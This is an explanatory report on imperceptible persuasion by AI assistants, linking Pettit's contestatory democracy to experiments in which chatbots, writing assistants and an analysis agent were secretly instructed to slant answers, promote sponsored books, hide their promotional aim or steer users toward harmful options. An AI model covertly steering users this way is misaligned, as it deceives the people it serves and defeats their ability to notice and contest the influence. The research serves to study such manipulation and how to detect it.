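# Imperceptible persuasion by AI and the visibility needed to contest it

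## What must be visible before an influence can be contested?

Imperceptible persuasion is influence that changes a person's opinion, choice or values without the person noticing. Advertisers and newspapers have long practised versions of it. Conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, bring it into private exchanges, where one company's software may answer millions of people's questions about their health, purchases and politics. An answer is slanted when it favours one side, option or value, whether or not anyone slanted it on purpose.

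Contestation means challenging a decision or an influence by raising an objection with someone who can change it. Contestability is the ongoing possibility of such a challenge, whether or not anyone makes one. Most philosophical writing on both concerns governments, whose decisions people usually notice, as when a tax bill arrives in the post. A tilted answer in a chat window may leave no such trace, which raises the question of what a person must be able to see in order to object.

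In a hypothetical town of 40,000 voters, a referendum will decide whether to allow small apartment buildings on streets where the rules now permit only single houses. Ana, who leans toward voting no, asks an AI assistant what the measure would do. The assistant gives four arguments in favour and one against, which it describes as a worry that some homeowners have. After reading this answer, which contains no false statements, Ana votes yes.

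### Why elections are not enough

The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed a theory of government in which objection is central. It starts from an old Roman idea of freedom, on which a slave with an indulgent master is still a slave, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continuing goodwill. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices more or less at will, even if they never use it. States have a great deal of this power, and the political problem is how citizens can keep it in check when they disagree about what the state should do.

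In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues for elections on the grounds that parties competing for votes will look for policies that the community's shared reasons support, and so will miss fewer of them. Elections are much weaker against the opposite error, in which a policy passes as serving the common interest but really serves a faction. A majority can vote for its own advantage, and insiders with office, connections or wealth can conceal what they are doing and work their own interests into policy. Concealment is therefore part of the reason Pettit gives for adding a power of challenge to the power of the vote.

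He compares citizens with newspaper editors. An editor controls an article by rejecting or rewriting it. Writers also tone down their copy in advance because they anticipate the editor's reaction, and the editor is partly responsible even for an article that runs unchanged, since the editor could have stopped it. Citizens who can challenge a law with some prospect of success have all these kinds of control over it, even if they never challenge it.

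The name for this arrangement is contestatory democracy. Pettit (2000), in *Sommario per punti*, the summary he supplied for the Italian edition of his 1997 book *Republicanism*, puts the point strongly: what matters is that the acts of government can survive challenge, more than that they spring from a popular will. He goes on to describe what a challenge needs:

- a basis for objecting. Officials must decide by considerations of common interest, so that an objector can argue that they used the wrong considerations or that the decision does not follow from the right ones.
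- a channel. People from every part of the community must have an effective way to raise the objection, and government needs protection from business and other powerful interests.
- a forum that can respond. Somebody must give the objection a proper hearing, which need not mean a popular one, under procedures that people generally find credible.

Pettit's lecture handout *Democracy* (2024) lists freedom of information first among the preconditions for every means of challenge, along with freedom of expression and association. His later seminar handout, *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), repeats the point and adds that those who make, execute or judge the law should explain their reasons in public terms. Those explanations give objectors a basis for their challenge.

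Both handouts cover freedom of information in one line, which is perhaps enough for a theory of the state. Pettit's usual example of an unwelcome decision is a prison that the authorities build in someone's backyard. The neighbours may not know why the prison is there, but they know it exists and can start asking about it, whereas Ana has nothing visible to ask about.

### Naming comes before blaming

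Sociologists of law came to the same gap by asking why so few of the wrongs people suffer become disputes. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), Felstiner, Abel and Sarat proposed starting the study before the courtroom, with injuries that the injured person has not perceived. They described three steps, with people dropping out at each: perceiving the injury (naming), holding somebody responsible (blaming) and demanding a remedy (claiming).

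*Blaming* requires the injured person to think that someone is responsible for the injury and is obliged to put it right, according to a companion article, *Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes*. Ana could work out that the assistant changed her mind and still see no grievance, because she thinks a chatbot has no obligation to be balanced. Felstiner and colleagues also described every stage as subjective and unstable, so a person may name an injury one week and no longer see it as one the next.

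An injury caused by persuasion is harder to name than most. A leaking ceiling doesn't affect a tenant's judgment of the leak, but Ana judges the assistant's answer using an opinion that the answer helped to form. Now that she has come to support the apartment buildings, she is likely to think that four arguments for them and one against is about the right balance.

Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) warned in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that even well-designed surveys of grievances cannot record many of the injuries that people never perceive. By the same reasoning, a shortage of complaints about slanted AI answers is weak evidence that such answers are rare.

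### The argument, step by step

Put together, these two bodies of work suggest a short argument.

1. Power over people's choices is legitimate only if those people, or others acting for them, can effectively challenge its use.
2. Nobody can challenge an influence that nobody can detect.
3. Some of the influence that AI systems have on opinions and choices goes undetected.

If this argument is right, some of that influence is illegitimate, however mild or well-meant. But each step of the argument needs some revision.

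The claim about legitimacy comes from a theory of the state, but there is good support in Pettit's own terms for extending it to the firms that run AI assistants. He worries about domination by private parties as well as by governments, and he counts misrepresenting an option to someone as interference, which includes manipulating how they understand it. A firm that can rewrite its assistant's instructions overnight has the means to do this to Ana. She is unaware of this, but Pettit holds that people can be under another's power without knowing it, and that someone who finds out later will recognise that they were less than fully free at the time. In his summary for Italian readers, he notes that domination is usually common knowledge among everyone involved, and gives covert manipulation as the main exception.

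But Pettit's theory covers only some slants. His serious objection is to power over the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating and managing one's own affairs, so a slant toward one brand of soap would hardly count. He also requires that the dominating party know of its power, and he disagrees with theorists who think that one can interfere unknowingly. An accidental slant that nobody at the firm knows about is therefore not interference, even if it changes as many votes as a deliberate one. (The Italian summary speaks of worsening someone's choices intentionally or "quasi-intentionally", so some accidental slants might still count.) Detection by the firm therefore matters as well, because a firm that learns of an accidental slant and leaves it in place can become answerable for it.

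Competition between firms can sometimes take the place of contestation. A defender of the firms might point out that Ana can change assistants, whereas nobody can easily leave the state's authority. But customers can leave because of a slant only if they have noticed it or heard about it from someone who did, so the market depends on visibility just as the courts do.

Pettit's newspaper example raises a problem for the claim that contesting an influence requires detecting it. If writers restrain themselves merely because an editor might object, control can work without anyone detecting anything. But the writers restrain themselves because they expect the editor to read their copy, and an editor who could never see it would not have this control. The defensible form of the visibility precondition is therefore that an influence is contestable only if someone could discover it, whether or not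 anyone has yet done so.

One exception is that Ana could object to the power itself rather than to a particular use of it, for instance by campaigning for a rule that no firm may give its assistant undisclosed instructions about a ballot measure. She would not have to show that any firm had done so. Pettit allows for such rules, which prevent abuses so that citizens do not have to contest them one at a time. Enforcing the rule would raise the same difficulty, however, because a regulator has to find a breach before it can punish the firm.

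That leaves the factual claim, which is easy to overstate. Experiments can show that users often miss a slant, but this alone doesn't prove that nobody could have found it, and the second step is about influence that *nobody* can detect. A journalist, a rival firm or a regulator might catch what Ana missed and object on her behalf. So the conclusion strictly holds only for influence that neither the user nor anyone else is in a position to discover. How much of that there is depends on what firms record and whom they allow to look, both of which people can change.

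### Five things that can go unseen

"Undetected" is also too broad a word, because Ana could be unaware of several different things, and she could know one of them without knowing the others.

She may miss the slant itself, because she cannot identify it from the answer alone. She needs a baseline, some idea of what an even-handed answer would have looked like, and such an answer would not always give equal numbers of arguments for each side. If most of the evidence favours the apartment buildings, four arguments for them and one against may be fair.

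Even if Ana notices the tilt, she may not know its purpose. A developers' association may be paying for the assistant, which runs on a local news site, and may have told it to present the measure favorably. The tilt may also be unintended. She could read the same sentences in either case, and she may well assume that the tilt reflects the evidence.

She may also fail to notice that her own view has changed. Her lean toward no was faint, and she never wrote it down, so by polling day she may remember having been undecided all along and see no change to explain.

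Ana may instead know that she changed her mind but get the source wrong. Tracing a view to what produced it is called attribution. That week she also read a leaflet and had a long talk with a neighbour who is looking for a flat. She remembers the neighbour's face better than the assistant's second paragraph, so she credits the neighbour.

Ana also could not see the pattern across many people, even with perfect insight into her own case. Suppose 10,000 of the town's voters ask the assistant about the measure, and 3 in every 100 switch from no to yes as a result. Those 300 switches move the margin by 600 votes, because each one takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If the measure passes by 400 votes, it would have failed without the assistant. Yet any single conversation might look harmless. The tilt might lie only in how often the assistant brings up traffic, or in which neighbourhoods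 hear about it.

The pattern also affects people who never used the assistant. Under Pettit's test, citizens have adequate control over government if those who dislike a decision have good reason to put it down to tough luck rather than to the authorities' hostility or indifference. He designed the test for states, but it fits this case uncomfortably well. A man who voted no will see the 400 votes and conclude, with no reason to think otherwise, that his side lost a fair contest.

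These gaps block a challenge at different points. Someone who sees neither the slant nor the change does not know there is anything to contest. Someone who sees the change but not its source will blame the wrong party, or nobody. Without knowing the purpose, it is hard to say whether the firm did wrong or was merely careless. The pattern matters most at the end, when a forum decides whether to act, because 300 switched votes are more likely to persuade it than one woman's second thoughts. But a researcher who compared thousands of answers might establish that the assistant favoured the measure, and estimate how many votes moved, without being able to say whether Ana's was among them. Ana would then still lack the evidence to support her own complaint, and the researcher would have no personal grievance to bring.

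### How an assistant comes to lean

An assistant can acquire the same tilt in quite different ways, and they differ in what they leave behind for an investigator.

Training is the deepest of them. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and it tends to absorb the assumptions about housing that are common in that writing. Developers then have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust it to give more answers like those rated highly. If the raters slightly prefer answers that sound hopeful about new building, the model will gradually come to sound more hopeful too. This preference need not be written down anywhere. It is spread across the billions of numbers that make up the model, and the developers may learn of it only by testing.

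A system prompt, the set of instructions a company gives the model before a conversation starts, works faster and leaves plainer evidence. Users normally do not see it. One line asking the assistant to stress the benefits of the housing measure would be enough to tilt every answer, and the company could add it shortly before the vote and delete it afterward. But somebody had to write that line, so there was a purpose behind it, and a copy may still exist.

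Defaults are the choices that apply when the user has not asked for anything specific, such as how many arguments to list, which to put first, which websites to search, and whether to finish with a recommendation. Somebody has to set them, usually for reasons unrelated to housing. If objections come last in a list, for example, a limit on length may cut them. Ana could have overridden most of these defaults by asking for the strongest case against the measure, but she would first have needed some reason to suspect that it was missing.

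An assistant may lean for all of these reasons at once, or a system prompt may correct a lean that came from training. A user cannot tell from the answer which of these is the case. The difference matters on Pettit's account of interference, because a firm knowingly influenced its users through the line in the system prompt, while the raters' drift may have affected everyone without anyone intending it.

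### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

One influential definition of manipulation makes secrecy essential. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. The victim may lose money, but they consider the damage to autonomy the deeper harm. Their examples in a related article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), include advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers, software that nudges workers, and psychological profiling of voters.

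By that definition, Ana may or may not have been manipulated. The influence was covert enough, but it is less clear whether it exploited a weak point. A one-sided list of true arguments may persuade her by giving her reasons, and its only fault may be that it omits others. Unnoticed influence is therefore a broader category than manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, and much of it may not target anyone.

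The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can happen in full view. He defines it as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a result and does not care whether the means of getting it help the other person see what reasons they have. Suppose the assistant had told Ana outright that only selfish people vote against housing. She would have seen what it was doing and might still have given way. Most people would want to call this manipulation, but the definition based on secrecy has trouble including it.

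Klenk seems to have the better definition of manipulation, since guilt-trips are a familiar kind and their victims often notice them. The visibility precondition holds under either definition, because it concerns what an objector needs and not what makes the influence wrong. But an objector would need different evidence under each. If manipulation requires secrecy, Ana has to show what she did not know. If it requires carelessness, her own awareness hardly matters, and the evidence is mostly in what the firm rewarded during training and wrote in the system prompt. Carelessness may be easier to show for someone who noticed nothing at the time, provided that someone can get the evidence from the firm.

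## Do people notice when an AI slants what it tells them?

The example assumes that Ana misses the slant in her assistant's answer. Since 2023, several teams have tested whether real users miss such things, using roughly the same experiment. They give people an AI system secretly set to favour one side, let them use it for a few minutes, and then ask what they noticed. Usually, most people report nothing wrong. But the share who do notice ranges from about one in ten to more than half, and part of that spread probably comes from how the researchers ask the question.

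### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock-up of Reddit that asked whether social media is good for society. About a third of the participants wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. It ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad for society in the other. People could accept a suggestion word by word, request another or ignore it.

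The slant was strong. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant offered supported the intended side, and only 8% were balanced. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good, and the assistant with the opposite slant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in opinion were 0.22 standard deviations in one direction and 0.19 in the other (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average).

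The researchers then asked whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of people whose view matched the assistant's noticed the imbalance. Of those it contradicted, 30% noticed, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Only about a third of the people who shared the assistant's view, and about a fifth of those it contradicted, said it had inspired or changed their argument.

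The gap between 10% and 30% suggests that people are partly detecting disagreement, since an assistant that argues your own side sounds sensible. However, Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier views only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly changed how people remembered them, so some of those counted as agreeing with it may have come to agree while writing. Still, if the pattern holds, people on the other side of the issue will make most of the complaints about a slanted assistant, and a firm could easily dismiss the complaints as partisan.

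Four of the same researchers and two new colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided and some with AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing and then wrote without an assistant.

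That third group deals with an obvious objection. Someone who meets a good new argument has a fair reason to change their mind, and the suggestions might simply have been informative. But people who read the list moved less than people who wrote with the assistant, who ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than the unaided writers. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its words. So the content of the arguments explains only part of the effect. (Why people take up an AI's reasons as their own is a question for the next section.)

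The second experiment measured change better because the researchers recorded its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before they wrote anything. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified food or fracking. The assistant's suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and modified food, and right on the other two. Participants' opinions moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

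In these experiments too, a majority of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced them. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* overstates what Williams-Ceci and colleagues found by describing the participants as completely unaware. Some participants did notice, and any complaint would have to start with them.

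In the second experiment, the researchers also told some people that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or right afterward. Neither message reduced the shift. This surprised them, since similar warnings protect people against misinformation.

Other experiments suggest that the failure is less general. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a classification task in which people who had read a warning copied the AI's systematic mistake less often. In the third, however, the warning only helped once people were working on their own again. While the AI was still making suggestions, they followed the wrong ones anyway. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject. It was less persuasive to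 those who had first read that its training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Hearing that the bias comes from a political opponent may give people a stronger motive to resist than hearing that a writing tool is slanted.

So noticing a slant is different from resisting it, and noticing may be enough for someone who wants to object. Ana could have complained to the firm the morning after the vote even if the answer had swayed her as much as it swayed everyone else.

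### Sponsored books

Political slant is hard to test because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as balance. Shopping allows a more reliable test because researchers know which products the system was promoting and can ask people to name them.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and asked each to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. One in five of the books that people saw carried a sponsored status, which the researchers' software had assigned at random. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time. The researchers divided the readers at random into five groups of about 400:

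- One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books, unlabelled, at the top.
- Another used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- A third used a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored books.
- A fourth used the persuading chatbot, but with a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book and a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some titles.
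- The last group used a persuading chatbot with further instructions to keep its aim from showing.

The chatbots ran on five leading models of early 2026, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the results did not differ reliably between models.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
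| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with labels and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot that hides its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but persuasion made a large difference. Labels did little to reduce it. The figure fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

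After the shopping task, the researchers asked people whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A person's detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. A low average could therefore mean that people suspected nothing, or that they suspected the wrong books.

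Most people suspected nothing. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of people reported any bias, but 80.1% of the products those people named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the products they named were sponsored. So the evidence was on the screen, and people who thought to look for it usually read it correctly.

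Some of them would have suspected bias anyway. The scores imply that roughly 12% of people using the search page and 10% of those using the neutral chatbot also reported bias. Their guesses about which books were sponsored were right only 24.4% and 37.6% of the time, respectively, not far from chance. Open persuasion seems to have doubled the number of suspicious people, and it gave them something specific to point to.

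Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot was talking. That seems right, because the survey asked about bias, and a reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a title may regard it as ordinary, openly declared advertising and answer no. The 35.1% for the labelled version therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of people overlooked the labels. Labelling a product is also different from telling people what the system's instructions are, which a later section discusses.

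The chatbot was much less persuasive when it hid its aim. Compared with the neutral chatbot, open persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 points and hidden persuasion raised it by 14, so concealment removed about three-fifths of the effect. In the transcripts, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than descriptions of other books when the chatbot persuaded openly, but only 29 words longer when it hid its aim. It also did less then to connect sponsored books to the reader's tastes. Salvi and colleagues estimate that differences of this kind account for more than 90% of the gap between the two versions.

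A company would therefore lose sales by hiding its persuasion. Even when the persuasion was open, 78% of users reported no bias, so the company would have little reason to hide it unless being caught were expensive.

In the transcripts, the chatbot almost always praised the sponsored books, but people were most likely to choose one when it cast doubt on the unsponsored books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, since the chatbot chose when to do it. But it shows how a person could read every word and still miss the slant, because they could take a dull description to mean that the book itself was dull.

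Salvi and colleagues also tested how attached people were to their choices by letting them swap the book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, and the researchers conclude that persuasion had produced genuine conviction. The swap is weak evidence for that conclusion. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet most people in every group took the dollar, which means few of them can have wanted their book very much.

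The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept it at first, so on balance roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels throughout, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. Most keepers stuck with their choice, perhaps because they liked the book, or because they had picked it in a few minutes and did not think it worth reconsidering.

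### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI adviser for three decisions, each with four options. The researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be harmful in different ways. Half the decisions in the study were purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and half were emotional problems, such as low self-esteem or criticism at work. Shoppers half expect a sales pitch, but people who ask for advice about a quarrel with a friend presumably do not.

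One adviser worked for the user's benefit. Another had a hidden aim of steering the user toward a particular bad option. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. People rated the options, talked with their adviser for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

The journal PNAS published the study in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the final results. The hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. Yet for purchases, 86.8% of people called the adviser with only the hidden aim helpful, and 78.9% called the one with added tactics helpful, compared with 97.5% for the honest adviser. For emotional problems, the figures were 86.5%, 75.6% and 87.2%.

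Sabour and colleagues take these ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. The ratings alone don't show this, because a customer can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he works on commission. In the purchase scenarios, the ratings also fell as suspicion rose. Without being asked, some participants in those scenarios mentioned ulterior motives in their written comments. None of those with the honest adviser did so, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only a hidden aim and 28.9% of those whose adviser also had the tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 2.5%, 8.1% and 9.7%, and those differences could be due to chance.

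The groups were small. The study split 233 people across six groups, so 13.2% is about five people. But a volunteered suspicion is stronger evidence than a yes on a questionnaire, because no question suggested the idea. Counting only volunteered suspicions also misses people who had doubts but didn't write them down, so these percentages are best read as minimums.

Adding the tactics did not reliably make the adviser more persuasive, though it seemed to make people more suspicious in the purchase scenarios. Together with the bookshop results, this suggests that people notice an assistant's slant mainly when its salesmanship is crudest. They have much less to notice when an adviser has the wrong goal but argues for it in an ordinary helpful tone.

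### When people do see a slant

Several studies report that people notice political slant quite well. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, chat with a model that leaned left, leaned right or stayed neutral. Participants discussed obscure political topics, including apartment-style housing like that on Ana's ballot, and divided a city budget. They moved toward the model's side, often against their own party's. For example, Democrats who had talked with the conservative model cut education spending by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5.

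At the end of the experiment, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model was biased. Of those who had used a biased model, 54% said it likely or definitely was. That is far above the 10% to 30% in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, but random guessing between yes and no would be right half the time. Whether the 54% reflects detection depends on how many users of the neutral model also called it biased. Fisher and colleagues set those answers aside because they were interested only in bias that people had missed.

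They also found that people who spotted the bias shifted about as much as people who did not. They treat this as tentative because the sample was small and people who spot bias may differ from the rest in other ways. The finding is consistent with the autocomplete experiments, in which warnings failed.

The largest body of evidence comes from political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who put 30 contentious questions to 24 language models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then judged the slant of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Republicans saw a stronger lean, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

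In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round covering the major models available by late summer 2025. Americans rated Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, the furthest left, although Musk has promised to make it politically neutral. Google's Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean.

These raters were probably responding to something in the text. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people, especially Republicans, saw less slant in the answers when the researchers added a short instruction telling the models to be neutral. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) offers some support from a different design, in which most participants correctly perceived whether the researchers had built a bot to lean left or right.

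Thousands of raters saw a slant in ordinary AI answers, while most users in the experiments missed a much heavier one, because the two groups had different tasks. Westwood and colleagues asked the raters to look for slant, which most people in the bookshop experiment never did. The raters had no essay to finish or purchase to make. They also weren't told which models wrote the answers, so they could not be reassured by seeing a brand they trusted.

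Raters also compared answers head to head. If Ana had seen her assistant's answer beside one that gave three arguments on each side, she would have spotted the difference at once, even if she could not say which was fairer. Ordinary users see only one answer, so they have nothing to compare it with.

The number of judgements also matters, and the raters made 180,126. Suppose 55 of every 100 judgements call a model's answers left-leaning and 45 call them right-leaning. Any single judgement is barely more informative than a coin toss, but the average of thousands leaves little doubt about which way people see the model as leaning. Collecting many judgements can therefore reveal a slant that almost none of the raters would notice alone.

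None of this settles whether the models were slanted. Jakesch and colleagues knew which way their assistant leaned because they had set it up that way, whereas Westwood and colleagues measured people's perceptions and had no known slant to compare them with. Hall concedes that people may find a wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased. Agreement between Democrats and Republicans makes the finding harder to dismiss as partisanship, but most of Westwood and colleagues' questions were about values, where no fact could decide which answer was balanced.

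People can miss manipulation even when they see a neutral response beside it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of AI responses in eleven scenarios, one manipulative and one neutral. People readily noticed commercial agendas, obvious bias and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Some recognised a manipulative pattern and still liked it because it was comforting or convenient. Shi and colleagues therefore treat noticing a cue separately from how a person interprets it and whether they resist it.

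### What a question about noticing can measure

The wording of a survey can push the result either way, because some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", so someone who tends to agree would have counted as missing the slant. The same person would have counted as noticing it in the study by Fisher and colleagues, which asked whether the model was biased. "Reasonable and balanced" also combines two judgements. A writer might think an assistant's suggestions were one-sided but reasonable, particularly if the writer agreed with them.

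The share of people who notice a slanted answer also means little unless we know how many would call a fair answer slanted. Imagine that 1,000 of the voters in Ana's town get her slanted answer and another 1,000 get a fair one, and that 300 people in the first group later say the assistant was slanted. Someone who looked only at that group would conclude that 30% of users noticed. If only 50 people in the second group say the same, the slant raised suspicion by 25 percentage points. If 280 do, people barely detect the slant, and most of the 300 were just wary of AI.

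The autocomplete experiments cannot separate these cases because their comparison groups had no assistant to judge. Sabour and colleagues can, since some of their participants had an honest adviser, and Salvi and colleagues come close with the neutral chatbot. Their figures therefore deserve more weight as measures of detection, even though the first study had a small sample and the second covered only e-books.

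Surveys of whether people notice slant also differ in what they cover. Jakesch and colleagues asked about the slant and its effect in separate questions. Salvi and colleagues asked about bias and promotional steering together, which mixes the slant with its purpose.

Asking people afterwards whether an AI was biased may make some of them suspicious for the first time, because the question gives them a reason to look back over the conversation that they would not have had at home. Others may have noticed something at the time and forgotten it, or may not want to admit that a machine swayed them. A direct question probably overstates the number of people who would have become suspicious unprompted, while counting spontaneous comments understates it.

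A few minutes with an unfamiliar tool is also a poor test of how people respond to one they have used for months. Long use gives people more chances to notice a slant, but it may also lead them to trust the tool enough to stop looking. Salvi and colleagues tested only a single session, and say repeated use could strengthen the effect or make people more sceptical.

A better experiment would start with an open question and ask about bias only afterward. Researchers would give some people a slanted assistant and others a fair one, then ask everyone to describe the conversation in their own words. Next they would ask directly about bias and have people mark any passages that seemed biased. Finally, they would show a second assistant's answer to the same request and ask again. The first answers would show what people notice unprompted, and the last would show what they could have noticed with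 something to compare. The difference matters for contestation because people can still act on a slant they missed at first if they can find it once they have a reason to look.

Even when only a small share of users notice bias, many people could still object. If 10,000 people used the persuading chatbot in the bookshop study, about 2,200 would report bias, and most could name a promoted book. But about 1,000 of every 10,000 people who used the neutral chatbot would also report bias. A regulator who received complaints about both chatbots could not tell from the number of complaints alone which company had told its chatbot to sell.

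## Do people know which of their judgements came from an AI?

Someone who misses an AI's slant during a conversation may still work out later where a new opinion came from. In the week after the referendum, Ana might ask herself why she switched, remember the assistant and write to the firm. The most informative test of this ability involved professional data analysts, who have more practice than most voters at explaining how they reached a conclusion.

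### Fifty analysts and a coin

Experts who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with a randomised trial. They asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. The cooperative's board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise close it. The analysts worked with data on the farms and help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

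The board had not defined productivity, so each analyst had to choose a measure. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the two options as crop yield per hectare and crop yield per dollar spent. This choice could decide the result. Suppose the advisers persuade a farm to buy more fertiliser, and its yield rises by 6% while its costs rise by 4%. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, well above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar by only about 1.9%. A competent analyst could defend either measure, depending on whether land or money is scarcer.

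Before the analyst began, a coin flip decided which measure the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that preference as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached the choice of measure, and make the best honest case for it. The agent might recommend yield per hectare because changes in fertiliser prices would not distort the figure or, if the coin had landed the other way, yield per dollar because farmers have to pay for the fertiliser. The instructions prohibited lying, inventing data and hiding awkward results, and let the agent drop its preference if the data clearly contradicted it.

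Separate flips set the agent's preference on the final recommendation and on three more technical decisions: which statistical method to use, whether to assess every member or only the enrolled farms, and whether large farms should count for more.

Analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time across the four technical decisions. A coin flip set that preference regardless of what the analysts thought, so they would have matched it about half the time if the agent had no effect. *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports rates from 81% on which farms to assess to 92% on which measure of productivity to use.

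The 86% includes analysts who would have picked the favoured option anyway. Analysts went against the agent in 14 of every 100 decisions. Because the coin was fair, the agent must have favoured the option an analyst was already set on in about 14 more. Subtracting both groups leaves 72 decisions in 100 that the coin determined, assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent. This matches the 72-percentage-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues report.

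Having a view in advance gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. In 38 cases, analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent recommended changing two of the plan's main decisions, the analyst accepted in a one-line reply.

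The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured closing it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But by then the earlier choices had largely fixed the estimate that the analysts were comparing with the board's threshold. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the four technical coin flips alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so it is a weaker result than the 86%, but it suggests that the agent shaped the conclusion mainly through steps that looked merely technical.

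### What the analysts could not see

The analysts whom the agent influenced knew it was an AI, read every argument it gave and could have asked for the case on the other side. They could not see that a coin flip had decided which option it recommended, and that it would have argued for the other just as confidently. Experts normally assume that a firm recommendation is based on the data. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that none of the analysts suspected someone had set the agent's position in advance.

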